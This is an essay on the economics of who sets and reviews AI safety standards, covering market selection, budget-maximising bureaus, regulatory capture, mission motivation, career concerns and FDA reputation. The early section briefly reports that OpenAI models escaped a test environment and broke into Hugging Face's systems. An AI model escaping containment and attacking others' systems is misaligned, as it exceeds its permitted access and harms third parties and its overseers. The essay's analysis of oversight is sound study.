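# The incentives of people who set and review AI safety standards

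## Who reviews AI safety, and what a market would do to their mistakes

AI safety reviewers set the conditions that an AI system, or the company behind it, ought to meet, or judge whether those conditions are met. Some write rules and technical standards. Others test models, read the safety documents that companies file, or approve products before launch. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

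Demand for reviewers grew quickly in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an AI agent attacking another company's live systems in this way. Nearly 30 countries now support a joint statement in favour of independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September.

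Giving reviewers more work does not ensure that they do it well. A company that keeps making unprofitable decisions eventually runs out of money and closes, but an official who writes a bad safety rule loses no money for it, and the office stays open.

### Selection by profit

Market selection is the process by which competition removes loss-making decisions and firms, whatever the motives behind them. The classic account is the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which starts from the fact that managers cannot see the future. Each action open to them has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can identify the most profitable action beforehand. Competition then eliminates firms that make losses and leaves those that realise a profit, regardless of the reasoning behind their decisions.

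Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although no traveller planned anything. Onlookers might call the survivors wise. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers start moving again and a different group looks wise.

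The market test is weaker than it may appear. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. Luck can also keep a firm in business for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's long survival is therefore poor evidence of good judgement. Alchian added that the more uncertain the world, the greater the chance that profits go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts.

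The argument was still central decades later, when *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a dictionary entry on the subject, opened with Alchian's passage on realised profits. The economist Sidney Winter objected that firms cannot copy a success if nobody knows what caused it, and that selection is weak where competition is weak. Both objections matter for frontier AI, where few companies compete and investors may cover a company's losses for years.

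Six years before Alchian, Ludwig von Mises drew a related distinction in *Bureaucracy* (1944), between management by profit and loss and management by rules and budgets. The owner of a business can let a branch manager decide almost everything, because the accounts will show whether the branch makes money. A manager who runs a loss can make excuses, but they do not keep the plant open. A public office sells nothing at a market price, so its superiors cannot use accounts to compare the value of its work with the cost. They control it by telling staff what procedures to follow and how much they may spend. Mises pointed out that even where the state sells something, a deficit does not prove failure, since the government may have wanted the low price that caused it.

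Mises thought rules and budgets were the only workable method for tasks like policing and running courts. He did not infer that officials are lazy or that these services ought to turn a profit. Writing an AI safety rule is the same kind of task. An official can follow every procedure, stay within budget and still produce a rule that lets through dangerous systems or keeps out useful ones, and no one could tell from the office's accounts.

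### The people who do the reviewing

Reviewers differ a good deal in how far they stand from a market. The table gives one current example of each kind.

| Reviewers | Example | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency officials acting for legislators | The European Union's AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | The sale of a model, through restriction, withdrawal or recall |
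| Members of technical standards committees | Joint Technical Committee 21 of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies | Mostly their own employers | No individual product |
| Staff of government AI institutes | The UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Taxpayers | Nothing; they test models by agreement with developers |
| Internal safety reviewers | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | The company | Nothing alone; they advise and the leadership decides |
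| Outside evaluators | Apollo Research | The developer that engages them | Usually that developer | Nothing; the developer decides on release |

Legislators rarely write the detail of a safety rule. They pass a general law and leave officials to apply it. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Office may first open a structured dialogue in which a provider of general-purpose models can offer commitments of its own, as Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Officials can ask for documents and then evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts for the evaluation and to request access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce the risk. *Article 93* also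 lets it ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Legislators have left officials to judge when a concern is serious and substantiated.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and Stan reported that the unit that would use them had 36 people. The Office began with the mildest step, formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that recall was possible "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described the remark as new in connection with actual incidents.

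Members of standards committees have no such powers, but they can delay a law by finishing their work late. A harmonised standard turns a legal duty into technical steps, and a company that follows them is presumed to have complied. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the reasons given in the amending law are that both the standards and the national authorities were late.

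Government institutes rely on persuasion and technical skill. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this testing has found safety problems that developers then dealt with before launch. Reviewers without a veto can evidently change a product, at least when the developer is willing. The paper also argues for more outside auditing, and several of its many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the argument.

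Internal safety reviewers are employees or board members of the company whose systems they judge. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Such reviewers see more than any outsider does, and see it earlier, but they may have to give unwelcome advice to the person they work for.

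Outside evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. California has begun to regulate who may do this work. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate some private auditors as independent verification organisations, officially recognised to assess AI systems. Developers need not hire one. If somebody later sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor who finds a serious fault therefore cannot stop a release. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has asked experts whether the state should go further and require frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on the company's premises.

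### Harm to people outside the company

Something like a market might not weed out AI safety reviewers' mistakes. A market penalises mistakes that cause losses to the firm, but the harm from an AI accident may fall mainly on other people.

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on extra testing that removes a 2% chance of a serious accident. The accident would cost the developer $50 million and everyone else $1 billion. On average the testing prevents 2% of $1.05 billion, or $21 million, in harm, so it is well worth the price. But the developer itself saves only 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, so on average it ends up $9 million worse off than a rival that skips the testing.

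More generally, let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *p* the chance of the accident it prevents, *L* the loss to the firm and *H* the harm to outsiders. The precaution is worth taking when *p*(*L* + *H*) is greater than *c*, but it pays the firm only when *pL* is greater than *c*. When *c* falls between those two amounts, selection by profit favors firms that skip the precaution.

Courts can narrow the gap by making the firm pay for *H*, but they may not close it, because the market selects firms on the profits they actually make and the figures above are averages. Even if the developer had to pay the whole $1.05 billion, a rival that skipped the testing would avoid an accident 98 times out of 100 and would then finish $10 million ahead. That rival is Alchian's venturesome and lucky firm, and it may drive the careful one out of business before anything goes wrong. A company also cannot pay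 more than its assets and insurance cover, so victims bear part of a very large loss whatever a court decides.

Brundage and colleagues see a similar problem in frontier AI, where careful developers have higher costs than less careful ones, who can make much the same safety claims. They expect trustworthy audits to help, since customers, insurers and government buyers could then tell the two apart and reward the more careful developers. This may well happen for faults that would harm customers, but it is harder to see why customers would pay extra to prevent a rare disaster that would harm strangers.

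The market affects internal safety reviewers indirectly, through their employer. Nobody buys their verdicts, and no profit figure shows whether a particular verdict was right, but their employer competes for customers. If a reviewer holds back a model for two months, the next quarter's results show the lost revenue but not the accident that the delay may have prevented. Managers who wish no one harm can still respond to those results by pressuring the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early so that a launch keeps its date.

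### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer who must say yes or no can make two kinds of mistake.

| | The system is acceptable | The system is unacceptably dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer clears it** | Correct approval | **False approval**: people face a danger that review should have stopped |
| **The reviewer blocks or delays it** | **False refusal**: people go without a system that would have been acceptable | Correct refusal |

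A reviewer can avoid all false approvals by refusing every system, or all false refusals by approving every system. A record of no accidents therefore means little unless we know what the reviewer refused. People who write standards make the same mistakes on a larger scale, because a standard that is too loose or too strict affects every system it covers.

A false refusal costs the developer sales straight away, while a false approval costs it only *L*, and only if the accident happens. Commercial pressure will therefore usually push a reviewer towards approval, even in a company whose managers care about safety.

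Reviewers also have trouble telling afterwards which box of the table a decision belongs in. Approving a dangerous model looks correct if the model happens to cause no accident, and there is no record of what a model would have done in public use if it was never released. Alchian noted that people can improve by trial and error only if they can class each trial as a success or a failure and compare it with what other actions would have brought. He doubted that businesses meet those conditions, but a business can at least judge by its profits, while a safety reviewer often has no comparable measure.

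Profit and loss combine motive, accountability and evaluation, which are separate matters for a reviewer. Motive is what the reviewer wants, which might be public safety, the respect of other specialists, a bigger budget, or a later job in the industry. The prospect of an industry job is one suspected route to capture, in which a reviewer comes to put the industry's interests above the public's. A reviewer is accountable if somebody can demand an explanation and impose consequences, such as dismissal or the loss of a licence. Evaluation means finding out whether the reviewer's decisions were good. A conscientious official can be wrong for years without anybody noticing. An auditor who cares only about fees may be very accurate, if the firm would lose its clients over inaccurate work. A minister can dismiss the head of an agency over an accident that no reasonable test would have caught.

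## The view that officials spared losses serve their own interests

Public choice is a branch of economics that studies officials and politicians as people with their own interests, much as economists study buyers and sellers. Before public choice, according to Weimer's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), economists tended to assume that governments intervened selflessly to correct market failures.

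The argument applies even to honest officials. Someone who leaves an AI company for a safety agency still wants a good salary, manageable work and the respect of colleagues. But without a market test, officials have more freedom to run the agency in a way that suits them, and they may sincerely believe that it suits the public too.

### A bureau that wants a larger budget

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Department of Defense, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He had published the core of it in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968), where he assumed that the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget. He argued that salary, power, reputation and ease of management all rise with the budget. He thought the assumption also worked for officials who mainly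 want to serve the public, because they need money to do it.

A bureau offers legislators a whole programme for a whole budget, as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, rather than selling its work by the unit. If legislators do not know the lowest possible cost of the programme, the bureau can ask for as much as it is worth to them.

Suppose that *Q* units of a bureau's work are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² to legislators and cost at least 20*Q* + *Q*², both in thousands of dollars. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before it and costs more.

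| Output (*Q*) | Value to legislators | Lowest possible cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,500 | −1,000 |

The efficient output is 20 units, where marginal value (100 − 2*Q*) and marginal cost (20 + 2*Q*) are both 60, so the public gains nothing from more output. But the bureau's budget keeps rising with output until 50 units. The bureau could not afford to produce that many, so it stops at 40, where the budget just covers the total cost.

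The public now gets twice the efficient output but no net benefit. The second 20 units add $800,000 in value and $1.6 million in cost, which cancels the net benefit of the first 20. The bureau produces too many units, but an auditor looking for waste would find none, because it produces all 40 as cheaply as anyone could.

For an AI safety agency, *Q* could be the number of models it tests, the hours it spends on each, or the number of companies it supervises. If *Q* counts tests, the first might check the most capable models for the worst dangers, and the last might check minor updates to harmless products. Niskanen also expected bureaus to promote demand for their work by appealing to a public "need". A safety agency could do this by stressing the dangers it studies. Its warnings might still be correct, but legislators would find it hard to tell whether they were.

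However, an agency that produces more is not necessarily stricter, since it might clear AI models quickly in order to report many completed reviews. Niskanen's model therefore does not predict whether officials will refuse or approve too often.

The result also depends heavily on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. If legislators can find out what 20 units cost, they can pay $800,000 for them and keep the surplus for the public. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, showed that a bureau with less bargaining power may produce less than a private industry would. He also found little support for Niskanen in studies of public spending. A bureau that maximised its budget would not expand output past the point where its budget starts to shrink, but in one survey he cited, only 6 of 19 estimates were clearly consistent with this.

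Most of those studies covered local governments, where legislators can judge the work fairly easily. Legislators probably know much less about what it costs to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, so Niskanen's assumption may fit AI safety better than rubbish collection. But legislators can also give an agency too little, as with the EU's 36-person unit, although a new agency may grow later. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe concluded that the legislature's behaviour matters more to the growth of government than the ambitions of budget-maximising officials.

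### Officials who want slack or interesting work

In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger questioned whether officials want bigger bureaus. On this view, officials care about slack, the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. They cannot take this money home, but they can use it to make their working lives easier. Niskanen revised his model in 1975 to account for this. According to Weimer, he had been troubled that his first model usually produced bureaus that did too much work but did it efficiently, which did not match his idea of a bureaucracy.

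If legislators still pay the full value of the work, the surplus column shows the slack available at each level of output. Slack is greatest at 20 units, so a bureau head who cares only about slack would choose that output, which is also the efficient one, but would charge $1.6 million for work that could cost $800,000. The other $800,000 might pay for extra staff and comfortable deadlines. A head who wants both size and slack would choose something between 20 and 40 units.

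Legislators would help by cutting the number of tests if an agency runs too many, but this would be a mistake if the agency runs the right number at twice the necessary cost. A safety agency also needs some spare staff because it can't predict when serious incidents will happen.

In 1991 the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy proposed another alternative, called bureau-shaping. He thought senior officials mostly want interesting, high-status work close to political power. They would happily pass routine work to other bodies and run a small agency that advises ministers, even if their budgets shrank. In AI safety, such officials might write strategy papers and meet company executives themselves, and leave repeated testing and checks of company filings to contractors.

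Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory on British reforms that moved much routine government work into separate agencies from 1988. They drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants. Politicians, rather than officials, had played the main part in creating the agencies. Some officials enjoyed management, and senior officials did more of it after the reforms. Interviewees may misremember or flatter themselves, but their answers do not fit the claim that officials reshaped government to escape dull work. Marsh and his colleagues still considered bureau-shaping an advance on budget maximisation.

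### How an industry comes to benefit from its own regulation

Niskanen and his critics studied what officials want from their agencies, while the economist George Stigler studied what companies want from officials. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from it. Economists came to call this capture.

Stigler thought an industry could want four things from government: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back rival products, and fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are often better for the industry than subsidies, which it may have to share with every new firm that joins. His example was American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive.

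Voters tolerate this because the cost to each of them is small. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to about $25 each, too little to justify a campaign. A few oil companies stood to gain far more each and could afford lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of Stigler's argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

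Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance business, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits were higher where farms had more trucks and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But limits were also higher where roads were better, as one would expect if states were trying to protect their roads. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The evidence supports the claim that organised interests affected the rules, but not that they alone decided them.

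In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and found that an industry settles for less than everything it could take from regulation. The more it takes, the more opposition it provokes, and the more it must spend to quiet that opposition.

Peltzman later came to believe that regulation serves the industry less often than Stigler had claimed. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepted that a rule may improve health or safety overall and still protect large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Similarly, mandatory audits of AI developers could prevent serious accidents and still protect large companies. If every developer had to pay $5 million for an audit, the cost would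 be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but might put a start-up out of business.

### Who might capture AI safety rules

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, a variant of Stigler's, to AI safety. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from by selling alcohol illegally. In R Street's version, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists and large AI companies are the bootleggers. Advocates make strict rules respectable, and the companies then shape the rules so that smaller rivals bear most of the burden.

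R Street argues that intense competition gives large AI companies a good reason to seek safety rules that benefit them. It reports that technical leadership has moved between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. But so many rivals may struggle to agree on what rules to ask for. The motive R Street describes is plausible, but it does not document a safety rule that came about this way. Advocates can also be right about a danger even when a company profits from the remedy.

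Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) goes further, arguing that governments have little incentive to care about long-term, global harms and strong incentives to speed up AI for their own purposes. Tabarrok also expects well-organised groups to bend rules against misuse in their own favour. But AI companies also have weak incentives to prevent harm to strangers, as the example of the $10 million precaution showed. Officials' poor incentives are therefore an argument against regulation only if officials would do worse than unregulated companies.

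Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked people close to the policy process how companies were influencing it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, with people such as congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most often.

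| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer debate, for instance by warning that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials in private, at dinners and at panel events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research and supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Developers withhold details about models and publicise favourable examples |
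| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the media, which in turn influence policymakers |

These numbers show in how many interviews each channel came up, but they don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached that point.

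Their main worry also differed from R Street's. Most feared that companies would secure weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, since few firms could enter the market anyway. Another said AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That second reason is weaker now than it was in 2024, as R Street now describes large companies with market share to defend.

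The interviews are best read as a record of early 2024, when the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI, so interviewees said little about enforcement. Now that the EU has powers to enforce its rules, researchers can compare what companies asked for with what officials do. They can also check whether more officials move to industry jobs once rules are in place, as some interviewees predicted.

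Companies can influence technical standards more directly, without bribing or even persuading an official, because their employees can help write them. Olson's argument applies here on a small scale. Employers mostly pay for members' time on Joint Technical Committee 21, which drafts the European AI standards, so a large company can afford to lend the committee an engineer for several years, while a consumer group may struggle to send anyone.

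Company employees also bring knowledge that the committee needs, so their presence alone does not prove capture. One interviewee raised a more specific concern with Wei and colleagues, that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. Late standards contributed to the EU's postponement, which fits this suspicion, but standards written largely by part-time members on an unfamiliar subject could easily be late without sabotage. A researcher would need the committee's drafts and voting records to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

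### A regulator that grows weaker while it learns

Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025), a chapter for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, considers an industry that is still gaining political power, whereas Stigler mostly studied industries that already had it. Policymakers do not yet know which AI rules would be best, and they will have to watch people use the technology to learn much of what they need to know. But wider use makes the industry larger, giving it more money and more employees whose votes politicians want. Policymakers may therefore lose the power to impose the best rules before they learn what those rules are.

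Suppose a government waits five years to see whether a type of AI system causes harm. In the first year, it could have withdrawn the system with little political opposition. By the fifth year, thousands of businesses and their employees may depend on the system, and they will all object to its withdrawal. The government then has better evidence but is less able to act on it. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

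He also expects early companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Newcomers may then copy that technology to avoid a political fight, leaving better approaches untried. This argument is theoretical and includes no measurements, and the speed of the race is unknown. Public opposition could also grow with the industry, as Peltzman's model would suggest, especially after a visible accident.

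Callander's remedies include setting up a dedicated AI agency early, with some protection from political pressure, though he recognises that the industry might capture it. Another option is to keep the sources of political power in different companies, for example by separating the firms with the most money from those with the most jobs.

### Limiting what officials can do

People who hold the public choice view generally want officials to have less discretion. Many would rely on liability, under which courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Judges have no agency to enlarge, and companies can use their own knowledge to decide which precautions are worth the money. But a company may still avoid the full cost through bankruptcy or luck.

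A narrow mandate limits an agency to a specific task, such as testing whether the most capable models can help people develop biological weapons. In Niskanen's terms, it stops the agency from adding work that is worth less than it costs. It also gives companies fewer decisions to influence. But a mandate written in 2026 may miss a danger that appears in 2028, and the agency would then have to ask legislators for new powers just as the industry Callander describes had grown stronger.

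The same problem affects sunset clauses, which end a rule or an agency on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause forces officials to justify their work, and it removes bad rules that nobody would bother to repeal. But it also lets the industry kill a good rule by blocking renewal. If Callander is right, the industry will be better able to do that in five years than it is today. The case for a sunset clause therefore depends on whether keeping bad rules is a bigger danger than losing good ones.

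Niskanen suggested letting bureaus compete for the same work or contracting it out to private firms. R Street prefers private rule-makers who would lose customers if their assurances proved unreliable. Niskanen also proposed that, for a given amount of output, senior officials' pay should fall as their budget rose. He accepted that this would require better measures of output, which is a serious obstacle for AI safety. If a careful test and a superficial one both counted as one completed review, an official could earn more by replacing the careful test with the superficial one.

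All these proposals assume that officials behave roughly as public choice theorists expect, which the theory alone cannot establish. Weimer describes the evidence for Niskanen's model as mixed, partly because researchers must also make assumptions about how legislators oversee the bureau. Capture is also hard to test, because strict rules can be read as large companies shutting out rivals and weak rules as companies escaping control, so any rule can count as evidence. To test for capture fairly, researchers would need to state beforehand which companies they expect to gain from a rule, then compare the decisions of officials who judge similar systems but differ in their exposure to those companies.

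The theory also cannot establish how many officials would put their own advantage first. Niskanen later acknowledged that some bureaucrats are zealots for their agency's work, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency in government. Weimer recalls that Niskanen once advised students facing a conflict between good analysis and a client's wishes to "keep your bags packed". A few years later, Niskanen left his post as chief economist of Ford rather than prepare analyses supporting car import quotas, which he thought were bad policy.

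## The view that mission and professional reputation keep officials to their task

Few teachers, nurses or police officers earn more for doing their jobs well, but most still do the work. In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson called it surprising that officials work at all rather than shirk at every opportunity.

Officials may work because they believe in their agency's mission or want other people to think well of them. Either motive could lead an AI safety reviewer to work carefully without any prospect of profit.

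### Hiring people who believe in the work

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and can pay a bonus only if a project succeeds. Some workers also value the success itself because they share the organisation's mission. A worker's effort depends on the bonus plus this personal value, so an employer can rely on belief in the mission instead of money. As long as workers have no good offers elsewhere, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and to the worker.

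Suppose a successful review is worth $50,000 to a safety agency, and each $1,000 of reward to the reviewer, in bonus or personal satisfaction, raises the chance of success by one percentage point.

| Reviewer | Personal value of success | Best bonus | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the agency's mission | $30,000 | $10,000 | 40% |
| Prefers a somewhat different mission | $10,000 | $20,000 | 30% |
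| Cares only about money | $0 | $25,000 | 25% |

On this view, reviewers who share the mission do better work for smaller bonuses than reviewers who don't. Besley and Ghatak point to American hospitals, where for-profits use performance bonuses for managers more than nonprofits do. But nonprofits might also avoid bonuses because their success is harder to measure, so the hospital evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

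Surveys also suggest that many officials care about their work. EconPol's *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* reports on a study that gave hypothetical choices to more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany. The officials had no important career or pay incentives, but their choices suggested that intrinsic motivation, an interest in the work for its own sake, played a large part in their decisions. However, the choices had no real consequences for them, and buying goods for a government is very different from testing AI models.

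A shared mission can make up for only a limited gap in pay. A researcher may accept half an AI company's salary to work on public safety but refuse a tenth of it. In Besley and Ghatak's model, when outside offers are high enough, the employer has to match them, less a discount for the worker's motivation. This is a serious problem for government AI institutes, which recruit from the same pool of new PhDs as the private sector. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reported that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities cannot match.

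Staff who believe in a mission may also resist changes to it. An agency might save money by replacing its specialists' hands-on tests with automated ones, but the specialists may have joined because they enjoy and believe in hands-on testing. If the change makes them work less hard, the agency could lose more than it saves. Besley and Ghatak think this helps explain why public agencies have a reputation for conservatism.

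### When an agency should want biased reviewers

Besley and Ghatak recommend hiring people who share the organisation's goals, but Prendergast (2007) concluded in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* that officials should often be more sympathetic, or more hostile, to the people they judge than their superiors are. Doctors should want to help their patients, but tax inspectors may do better work if they dislike tax evaders.

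Sympathy for the people they judge makes officials work hard only when those people would benefit from accurate decisions. Suppose half of all new AI models are safe. A developer would earn $10 million from launching a safe model and $15 million from launching a dangerous one, perhaps because the capabilities that make it dangerous also make it useful. If an accurate reviewer cleared only the safe models, the developer would earn an average of $5 million per model. If the reviewer decided by tossing a coin, the average would be $6.25 million. A reviewer who wants the developer to do well therefore has little reason to investigate carefully, while a hostile reviewer has good reason to do so.

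If launching a dangerous model would cost the developer $15 million in lawsuits and lost customers, deciding by coin flip would lose it an average of $1.25 million per model, while accurate review would still earn it $5 million. The sympathetic reviewer would then investigate harder.

Complaints strengthen the case for hostile reviewers. A 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* compares officials to a shop assistant who makes random mistakes when giving change. Customers point out the mistakes that leave them short and can keep quiet about the rest, so they gain from a careless assistant. Similarly, a developer would protest a false refusal but not a false approval.

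But the draft assumes that officials always report what they find, so bias affects only how hard they look. A reviewer hostile to AI companies might also exaggerate a danger, and few people outside the agency could tell.

An agency also cannot count on attracting staff with the bias it wants. If applicants' views differ enough, Prendergast expected the job to attract both the people the agency most wants to hire and those it least wants, while people with moderate views stay away. An AI safety agency might therefore end up with some staff who scrutinise every claim a developer makes and others who joined to speed up approvals. Offering more money for results might not help, because it could attract people who care little about either scrutiny or faster approvals.

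### Working to show talent

Officials who do not care about the mission may still want a promotion or a better job elsewhere. Economists call this motive career concerns. Jean Tirole explained the idea in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), using a simple model by the economist Bengt Holmström. Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Tirole published the main application to government agencies in 1999.

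In Holmström's model, an official's result *x* is the sum of talent *θ* and effort *e*. Employers see only the result, and even the official does not know their own talent. Employers know how much effort people in this job normally make, *e*\*, so they infer a talent of *x* − *e*\*, and next year's salary will equal that amount.

An official who makes one unit more effort than normal therefore looks one unit more talented and earns one unit more next year. If *δ* is the value today of one unit of pay next year, the official keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost more than *δ*. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge talent, so it does not mislead them, but an official who slacked would look less talented than they are.

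The incentive fails if future employers cannot see the result, or if the result reveals little about how well the official would do in another job. Tirole was particularly interested in jobs where talent shows only with effort, which he represented by multiplying talent by effort instead of adding them. With no effort, a brilliant official and a poor one get the same result. If employers expect no effort on a task, they ignore the result, so the official has no reason to try. If they expect effort and watch the result, the official works. Either situation can last, even with the same task and the same official.

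A second mission weakens the incentive because each result depends partly on luck. Suppose average talent is 1, luck on each task varies as much as talent does, and an official makes one unit of effort in total. If the official puts all of it into one task, employers attribute half of any unusually good result to talent, so a little extra effort raises expected future pay at a rate of one half. If the official splits the effort equally between two tasks, talent contributes the same amount to the combined result, but luck adds twice as much variation. Employers then attribute only a third of an unusually good total to talent, so the reward for extra effort falls to one third.

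Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, the working-paper version of their article, found that fuzzy missions, where outsiders do not know which goal the agency is pursuing, are worse still. Tirole compared this to a student who passes Latin and fails mathematics. The student may have studied only Latin, or may have worked hard at mathematics but lacked the talent for it. An employer who cannot tell which will give the student less than full credit for the pass and less than full blame for the failure.

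Professional training can give an agency a clearer mission. Tirole noted that lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission stress the legal side of a case and economists stress the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession. Machine-learning researchers at a safety agency may work hard on a new way to break a model's safeguards because other researchers will admire that work. They may put less effort into checking a company's incident records, even if the public needs both.

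A clear mission can therefore lead officials to neglect work outside it. Wilson observed that diplomats in the US State Department took little interest in embassy security because it was not central to their work. Employers may also reward the wrong result. Tirole gave the example of a government lawyer who builds a career on the number of cases won, and so has little reason to ask whether they were the cases most worth bringing.

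The theory also suggests why some agencies turn down new work, which Niskanen's budget-maximising officials would never do. Officials who know they are good at their present tasks may not want to risk their reputations on unfamiliar ones. Tirole offered this only as a conjecture and thought fear of more oversight might explain these refusals just as well.

### How reputation made the US drug regulator powerful

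*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs that several audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. A regulator's audiences include politicians, courts, journalists, scientists, companies and the public.

The best-known study of such a reputation is about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the magazine Asterisk, more than 100 patients died in 1937 after taking an untested medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide. The FDA worked hard to recover what was left of it, and Congress soon gave the agency power to check that drugs were safe before they went on sale. Congress expanded the agency's powers in 1962, after the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey declined to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries.

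In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argued that the FDA had cultivated a reputation for competence and vigilance over many years. This reputation helped it regulate a powerful industry and resist attempts to limit its authority, but also constrained what it could do. He considered the common view that disasters created American drug regulation too simple. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he complained that earlier writers had treated the FDA as either purely altruistic or hungry for power. An official who wants the agency to look competent may be partly altruistic and partly hungry for power.

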